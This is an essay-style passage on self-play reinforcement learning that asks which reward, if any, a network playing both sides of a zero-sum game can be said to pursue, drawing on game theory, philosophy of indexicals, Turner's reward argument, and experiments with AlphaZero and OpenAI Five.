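In an asymmetric game, the full gradient of one side's return can be nonzero, so it might give a planner some guidance. Assigning sides by coin toss makes the game symmetric, which removes this possibility. Lazarsfeld and colleagues trace the study of symmetric learning to early game theory, including work by Gale, Kuhn and Tucker (1950).

Each player first chooses a policy for both roles. A coin toss then decides who plays which role, and the players learn the result before they move. Let J(x, y) be the first role's average return when it uses policy x and the second role uses y. A player with policies x and y who meets an opponent with policies x′ and y′ has an average return of

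½ J(x, y′) − ½ J(x′, y)

Swapping the two players reverses the sign, so every pair of policies averages zero against itself, as in any symmetric zero-sum game.

In the lopsided version of matching pennies, the matcher loses 2 for showing heads against tails. A network that always shows heads in both roles gets +1 as the matcher and −1 as the mismatcher. Its average is zero, even though it could get +2 as the mismatcher by showing tails instead.

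Before the coin toss, this improvement is worth half of 3, or 1.5, to a player whose opponent stays the same. If both players adopt it, the matcher gets −2 and the mismatcher gets +2, so each player's average over the toss is zero again. A planner who expects the opponent to use the same rule therefore gains nothing from fixing the mistake. A player who already knows it is the mismatcher gains 3 if the matcher keeps showing heads.

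Assigning sides at random therefore gives the shared policy a reward that favours neither side but can't guide improvement. The goal of doing well for "my side" gives guidance only if "my side" means a different side for each copy.

### How much a rare position counts

The 2024 paper distinguishes two further ways of valuing a change. The *ex-ante* value, calculated before the game begins, is how much the change would raise the player's average payoff. The *de se* value is how much the player would gain from its present position onwards. If a better move gains 1 in a position that occurs in one game out of 100, its ex-ante value is 0.01 and its de se value is 1.

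Tewolde and colleagues argue that AI systems and teams should use the ex-ante value, because the performance of the whole rule is what matters. Using the ex-ante value also avoids defining beliefs about being in a position the rule never reaches.

The one-sided gradient is ex-ante in this sense if the average is for only one side. Mistakes in a position that comes up in 1% of games have little effect on the update, because few of the records include it. KataGo's weakness with rings of stones fits this pattern. The original average poorly predicts how the policy will perform against an adversary that makes such positions common.

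### When each side is itself a team

An OpenAI Five team with full reward sharing can be described as one player with imperfect recall, because its five copies have the same reward but separate memories. The 2024 paper studies zero-sum games between players with imperfect recall and lists teams with limited communication as an important application.

The minimax theorem can fail in these games. In the paper's example, a football player taking a penalty must choose left or right twice, once before the whistle and once just before the kick. By the second choice, the player has forgotten the first. The shot goes to one side only if both choices match, and the goalkeeper then tries to guess which side.

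If every choice is random, the shooter averages 0. Choosing left at both points would raise this to 1 against a goalkeeper who dives at random, but a goalkeeper who expected it would always dive left. If the shooter chooses each side equally often to stay unpredictable, the two choices often disagree. The shooter can guarantee an average of at most 0, while the goalkeeper can hold the shooter to an average no lower than 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a game with a gap of this kind never has a Nash equilibrium, so this game has none.

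Causal equilibria still exist in every such game, and choosing at random throughout is one of them here. When the first choice is random, changing only the second doesn't make the two agree more often. One-sided gradient training would therefore have zero gradient at this point, although the shooter could do better by changing both choices together.

The shooter could solve the problem by tossing one coin beforehand and using the result for both choices. Tewolde and colleagues exclude this because the shooter would have to remember the result. A program could help a team in the same way by giving all five copies a common random number. OpenAI Five's copies may have needed this less than the shooter does, since they could coordinate using their nearly identical observations.

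## Which reward, if any, is the agent's own?

When one network plays both X and O, "the agent's own reward" could mean at least five things:

- the reward of the side that a copy is playing
- the total over both copies, which is always 0
- the average reward a player can expect before a coin toss decides the sides, which is also 0
- no reward at all, because rewards shape the network without becoming something it wants
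- the designers' aim, such as beating human professionals

A useful answer should explain why training changes the weights and predict how the network will play after its copies swap sides. It should also predict what a copy would do if a move gave both sides a small reward. Most of the work behind these answers concerns people or single agents, so applying it to two opposed copies of a network extends the original arguments.

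The word "own" can describe three relationships between a network and a reward. The training rule may use the reward to credit the network's moves, the network may behave as if it were pursuing the reward, or the network may represent the reward internally as a goal and choose moves accordingly. One of these can hold without the others. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on how AI systems acquire goals, cites the example of natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more offspring but has produced people who use contraception.

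### The reward of the side it is playing

A copy that plays X earns X's return, so that return is the obvious candidate for its own. The same network may play O in its next game, so a fixed preference for X would not fit its play. It could instead prefer "my side", where "my" refers to whichever side the copy is playing. Philosophers call words like "my", "I", "here" and "now" *indexicals*.

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. Then he realised that the sack was in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with it only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

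David Lewis published a related example in the same year. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god it is. Two copies of a network would be in a similar position if they received a full description of the game but not which side each was playing. This is why a network without a role label had nothing to learn from in matching pennies.

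Opposed rewards need not be contradictory if the agent's preference is indexical, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it. Two hungry people can both think "I want the last slice" and still be in conflict, because "I" refers to a different person each time. Likewise, AlphaGo Zero's labels give the two players opposite numbers, but every label follows the same rule, which is to score the game from the viewpoint of the player to move. Liu and colleagues describe self-play as using the same model "to optimize for opposing objectives", but one could also call this a single objective applied from each player's position.

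This answer explains why training changes the weights, because it matches the one-sided gradient, in which each side's return affects only that side's moves. It also predicts that the network will play to win from whichever side it gets. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish fits this prediction, since AlphaZero won games with both colours, whereas a program that played for White to win would have played to lose as Black.

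The philosophers Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, attribute to AlphaZero a desire to arrange the pieces into a winning position. They hold that it is appropriate to attribute a desire to a machine when doing so helps predict its behaviour. In self-play, this desire predicts what AlphaZero does only if "a winning position" means a win for the player's own side. If it meant a win for White, the copy playing Black would help White. If it meant a win for either side, the two copies would work together towards a quick checkmate. By Jebari and Lundborg's standard, therefore, the desire has to be indexical.

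They also argue that AlphaZero has no desire to win chess matches in general. If it did, and had suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. "My side" should therefore mean the copy's side in the current game. Nothing in AlphaZero's play suggests that a copy would sacrifice this game to help later copies win more often.

### Goals that come from a history of learning

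One could object that good predictions are too weak a basis for saying that a network has a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, instead proposes a particular kind of history of learning or selection as the basis. A heart has a function because of its evolutionary history, but it isn't an agent. An image classifier learns, but each output is right or wrong only for the current image and has no effect on the next one. Reinforcement learning systems, by contrast, learn to produce outputs because those outputs help them do well later, so Butlin counts them as agents.

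On this account, a network trained by self-play has a different goal in each role. Training made certain moves more probable for X because they had led to wins for X, and did the same for O. The players' total reward never changed, so no move became more probable because it had raised that total. The account doesn't require the network to represent winning as a goal.

Butlin specifies that the agents are particular implementations of algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. This seems to suggest that the copy owns the goal, rather than the abstract policy. But a copy at the start of a new game hasn't yet learned anything itself. Earlier copies played the games that shaped its weights, so on this account it has a goal only if it can inherit their history.

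Selfish preferences also raise a problem when an agent expects to be copied. Suppose an experimenter will copy a selfish agent tonight and then let one copy choose between $1 for itself and $2 for the other copy. Today the agent has no reason to favour either copy, so it hopes the copy will choose the $2. But if the copy is still selfish tomorrow, it will take the $1. The agent therefore has a reason to change its preferences before it is copied.

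This reason does not apply in a zero-sum game. If the copy can only take $1 from the other copy or give it $1, the total is zero either way, so the original agent has no preference between taking and giving. A preference for "my side" is therefore stable in self-play, but only because caring about the total doesn't favor either action.

### The total, and the average before the coin toss

The best argument for counting the sum of both returns as the agent's reward treats the weights as the agent. Training updates the weights using both returns, so counting only one would be arbitrary. In a zero-sum game the sum is always zero, however well the policy plays, just as someone who plays both hands of a poker game with their own money can't win or lose anything.

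The average before the coin toss starts from a player who doesn't yet know which side it will be on. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea in ethics. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being in anyone's position would prefer the society with the highest average welfare. The copies of a network have the same policy and one of them plays each side, so a copy picked at random can expect

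½ × (X's expected return) + ½ × (O's expected return)

The average of the two sides' rewards is half their total, so the average and the total rank policies identically in every two-player game, whether or not it is zero-sum. They could lead to different choices only if the player cared about risk or fairness, for example by preferring a guaranteed 0.5 for each side to 1 for one side and 0 for the other.

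Both quantities are zero for every policy, from random to expert, so neither explains why training changes the weights or predicts how the policy will play after it swaps sides.

The total also depends on how programmers score the results. TD-Gammon used 1 for a win by White and 0 for a loss. If each player's score followed this convention, the total would be 1 in every game instead of 0. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes a variant of AlphaZero that needs only a ranking of outcomes, such as large wins above narrow ones. A ranking has no amounts to add up across players, so there is no total. Each side's interest is still well defined, because the ranking shows which outcomes are better for that side.

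### No reward at all

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that it is a mistake to assume that trained agents want reward. The main example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever the robot succeeds, and training strengthens the computations that led to success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so if the robot later discovers what the button does, Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to press it.

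Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Turner accepts that training could produce such an agent but doubts that it usually would.

The argument suits the noughts-and-crosses network well. The network's input is the board, which contains no reward. The game engine reports +1 and −1 to the training program after the last move, when neither copy has anything left to choose. Similarly, a chess student who plays both sides of a practice game can learn afterwards from the winner's good moves and the loser's mistakes without having a conflict of interest.

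If rewards only shape the network by changing its weights, there is no puzzle about how it can want two opposite rewards. This view is less useful for predicting what the network will do in unfamiliar situations. Turner points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. In noughts and crosses, a reward of +1 always accompanies completing a row of one's own marks. A network could have learned to seek good results, to complete rows, or to reach positions that resemble earlier wins, and all three would look much the same in training.

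Changing the rules could distinguish a network that seeks good results from one that has only learned to complete rows. In one variant of noughts and crosses, a player who completes a row loses. If the input announced this rule, the first network would avoid rows, provided it understood the announcement, while the second would keep losing. Neither network would prefer X or O as such. Even a network with no desire for reward would play competently after switching sides, because its learned habits would depend on which side it was playing.

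### Does this apply to programs that search?

In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay addresses *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without a model of what will happen next. SPIRAL and OpenAI Five use such methods. AlphaGo Zero's search has a model, because it can use the rules of Go to work out the position after any sequence of moves.

When a line in this search reaches the end of the game, the program can use the actual result to favour moves that lead to better results for the player making them. In such positions, the program pursues the result that training rewards. Earlier in the game, the search mostly pursues the network's forecast of the result, which can be badly wrong, as KataGo's forecasts about rings of stones were. How far AlphaGo Zero pursues its reward therefore depends on how close the game is to its end and how accurate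 the forecasts are.

Another exception comes from theorems that guarantee some learning methods will find the policy with the highest reward if certain conditions hold. Turner replies that these conditions typically require trying everything, which no agent can safely do in the real world. But a program can try every move in noughts and crosses, which has only 5,478 reachable positions.

Even perfect play wouldn't be enough to show that a player meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The engine gives +1 for every win and for nothing else, so the player never has to choose between the reward and the win. To run Turner's test, a researcher would have to separate the two, for example by letting a player get +1 without winning.

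*Two notions of a goal* accepts that agents usually don't pursue reward as such but argues that reward does more than shape habits. It distinguishes *target states*, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from a *success metric*, which measures how valuable states are, and treats reward as the success metric. It argues that an agent that keeps learning throughout its life needs a success metric to weigh acting on what it already knows against exploring something that might be better.

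The distinction between a target state and a success metric is useful for self-play, where the target state can be a win for the copy's side and the success metric can be the reward of +1 or −1. But the argument about exploration doesn't show that this metric belongs to the copy. In AlphaGo Zero, a fixed rule sets how much the copy explores, and the learning happens later, so the reward is a success metric for the training process as a whole.

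Whether the total of the two sides' returns is the agent's own reward depends partly on what "agent" means. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* notes that one can treat the policy as the agent and the optimiser that updates it as separate, or treat both as parts of a single agent. In self-play, this larger agent would use both returns, but it would still apply each side's return to that side's moves, so the total wouldn't guide its learning.

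### What the designers wanted

A football coach who splits a squad into two teams for a practice match wants the players to improve and doesn't mind which team wins. Similarly, the designers of a self-play program want the policy to improve, whichever copy wins. Strength against outside opponents can also rise during training, unlike the average score in self-play.

Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI's goal is to find a policy that maximises the chance of beating professional human players. In an appendix, they also write that "our agent's ultimate goal is to win the game". The first claim is about OpenAI and a particular group of opponents, while the second is about the agent and the game it is playing.

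Artefacts often get their purpose from their makers. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg* argues that one can say people designed a robot vacuum cleaner to clean rooms without attributing any goal to the machine. Similarly, OpenAI Five could have the purpose of beating professionals even if no copy of it wanted to beat anyone. That purpose would also stay the same if it switched sides, because the designers wanted it to win from either corner of the map.

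The designers' aim explains many decisions about training, such as adding older opponents to prevent strategy collapse, but it doesn't explain individual updates. OpenAI Five learned from self-play, so a typical update depended on what happened in games between copies of the network, not on play against professionals. Training would still have reinforced a change that won more self-play games even if it made the program weaker against people.

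In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the many small rewards and trained a network only on wins and losses. It learned much more slowly, but it reached a skill rating of 155, while a hand-written program that can beat beginners rates around 105. From watching its games, the researchers thought that it played the opening less effectively than the usual version but had learned to coordinate fights later on. The designers' aim was the same for both versions, so it can't account for this difference, whereas the rewards that training credited might. (The experiment also made the network take account of rewards much further ahead, which could be part of the reason.)

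### Why strong play can't settle the question

The copies' behaviour in a zero-sum game rules out surprisingly few preferences. Suppose a copy values an outcome at

own return + w × opponent's return

The number w is the weight it gives to the opponent's return. A selfish copy has w = 0, a copy that cares about both equally has w = 1, and a spiteful copy that wants to get as far ahead as possible has w = −1. In a zero-sum game the opponent's return is the negative of the copy's own, so the value becomes

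(1 − w) × own return

For every w below 1, this is a positive multiple of the copy's own return, so a spiteful copy, a selfish copy and one that cares 90% as much about its opponent as about itself would all rank moves in the same order. The value is zero for every outcome only at w = 1, where the copy has no preference.

A copy that cared equally about both sides would have no reason to play well, so strong play is evidence against equal concern. It isn't evidence that the copy is selfish, because against an ordinary opponent, a copy that shared its designers' aim of winning games would choose the same moves as a selfish one.

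Play can sometimes help distinguish between similar preferences. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* reports that once AlphaZero is certain to win, it often makes moves that people see as clearly inferior. It gives up points in Go or takes longer than necessary in chess, since neither affects its reward. This fits a preference for winning and counts against a preference for winning by as much as possible. But total points or moves are not the total reward, so these games don't show how much weight, if any, the network gives to the other side's return.

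### A test with a shared bonus

A game could distinguish these preferences only if it allowed joint gain. Suppose one copy can choose between two moves near the end of a game. The ordinary move gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, so its expected return is +0.2 and its opponent's is −0.2. The other move gives both players a bonus.

In the easiest version, the bonus move leaves the copy's chance of winning at 60%. A copy that cared about either its own return or the total would take the bonus. A copy that cared only about winning would be indifferent.

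If the bonus move lowers the copy's chance of winning to 55%, the copy's expected return from the game falls to +0.1 and its opponent's rises to −0.1. With a bonus of 0.05 for each player, the copy gets 0.15 in total, which is less than the 0.2 from the ordinary move, but the two players together get 0.1 instead of 0. With a bonus of 0.15 each, the copy gets 0.25 and the two together get 0.3.

| What the copy cares about | Free bonus | Costly move, bonus 0.05 | Costly move, bonus 0.15 |
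|---|---|---|---|
| Its own side's return | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| The total over both copies | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The average before the coin toss | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Winning, as the designers intended | Indifferent | Refuse | Refuse |
| No reward, only learned habits | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |

The size of the bonus could even measure how much a copy cares about its opponent. If the bonus is b for each player and the move costs the copy c in expected return, the copy should accept when

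b × (1 + w) > c × (1 − w)

In the example, c is 0.1, so a selfish copy accepts any bonus above 0.1. A copy with w = 0.5 accepts any bonus above about 0.033, and one that cares about both equally accepts any bonus. A purely spiteful copy never has a reason to accept. A researcher could distinguish the spiteful copy from one that only wants to win by adding a move that takes reward away from the opponent without affecting the result.

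Only one copy should get the choice, and only once. If both copies had it, a copy might accept because it expected the other to do the same, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Accepting could then be in its own interest even if it didn't care about the other copy.

### Running the test

AlphaGo Zero would be a poor subject for this test because neither its network nor its search is designed to take a bonus into account. Researchers could add the bonus to the values that the search compares, but they would have to decide whose bonus counts for which player. The program's choices would then reflect that decision and give no evidence of what self-play had taught it.

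A language model is a better subject, since the prompt that assigns its role can also describe the bonus. The researchers would have to test the model without first training it on games with the bonus. If training included the bonus in each player's return and credited each return to that player's own moves, it would teach the model to accept bonuses worth more than what the player gave up for them. The test would then measure the effect of that training. MARSHAL's bonus for correctly formatted moves has this limitation, because both players could earn it throughout training.

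Language models also learn from human writing about cooperation, fairness and competition before they play any games, so a model that accepted a bonus despite an attached loss might be following an ordinary human norm. Researchers could test the model the same way before and after self-play and compare the results. They could also swap the roles and describe the payoffs in different words, which would help separate a stable preference from a reaction to a particular prompt.

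If the model started accepting bonuses at about the point where they made up for what it gave up to get them, in both roles and under several descriptions, that would be good evidence that its behaviour fits the return of its own side. Erratic choices would be more consistent with habits that never became a general preference. No result would by itself show that the model represents its return as a goal, because a policy can follow a consistent rule without representing it.

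### Looking for a goal inside the network

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to infer what an agent like OpenAI Five intends. A hero might attack a tower as part of a plan to destroy it, or just because attacking it does the most damage in the next few seconds. The researchers trained small additional networks to use OpenAI Five's internal memory to predict future events, including whether its team would win and which enemy buildings each hero would soon help destroy.

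In the first game of the 2019 final, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning fell about 5 minutes in, after the human team had killed several of its heroes. It reached 95% at around 18 minutes, when OpenAI Five had killed three of the humans' heroes in a row and gathered its own in the middle of the map. In another episode, two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower, and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose. It fell back to zero when human players chased them away, and computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later.

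The memory evidently contained information about what each hero was likely to do next, and the predictions for the tower look much like a plan that the heroes abandoned. Training the building predictors didn't change the main network, so this information was already in the memory. The evidence about winning is weaker, because training the win predictor slightly changed the main network and could have put some of the information there.

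The win predictor's target was 1 if "we" won and 0 if "we" lost, where "we" meant the copy's own team, so the two teams in a self-play game would have opposite targets. This matches other evidence that game-playing networks represent positions relative to a side, such as the "mine" and "theirs" directions in Othello-GPT. But the predictor's output doesn't show which outcome, if any, the copy prefers, because a spectator can forecast the winner accurately without caring who it is, and a player can be sure of losing and still want to win.

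OpenAI's program for choosing heroes before a game used the network's predicted chance of winning for every possible pair of teams. It picked the hero that gave its own team the best chance, assuming the opponent would also choose as well as possible. A program for the other team could have used the same forecasts to pick heroes that made that chance as low as possible. The forecasts helped one team only because the program chose heroes to maximise that team's predicted chance of winning.

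Better evidence of a represented goal would come from changing it. Researchers would need to find something inside the network that stands for "my side should win" and reverse it without altering the network's information about the board. If the copy then looked for good ways to lose, its choices would depend on the goal as well as on the forecast. If it played random or illegal moves instead, the change would probably have just damaged the network. Reversing "mine" and "theirs" would not be enough, because the copy might then simply mistake the opponent's pieces for its own and play for the other side.

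Even this might not amount to a desire. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on a later paper by Butlin, uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, but he finds no value in doing so and the urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. His behaviour is easy to predict, yet it seems odd to say that he has a reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that a desire must not only represent a goal but also play a role in practical reasoning and form part of a coherent set. A network that plays only noughts and crosses has no wider set of concerns for winning to belong to, so by this standard it could represent a win for its side as a goal without wanting to win.
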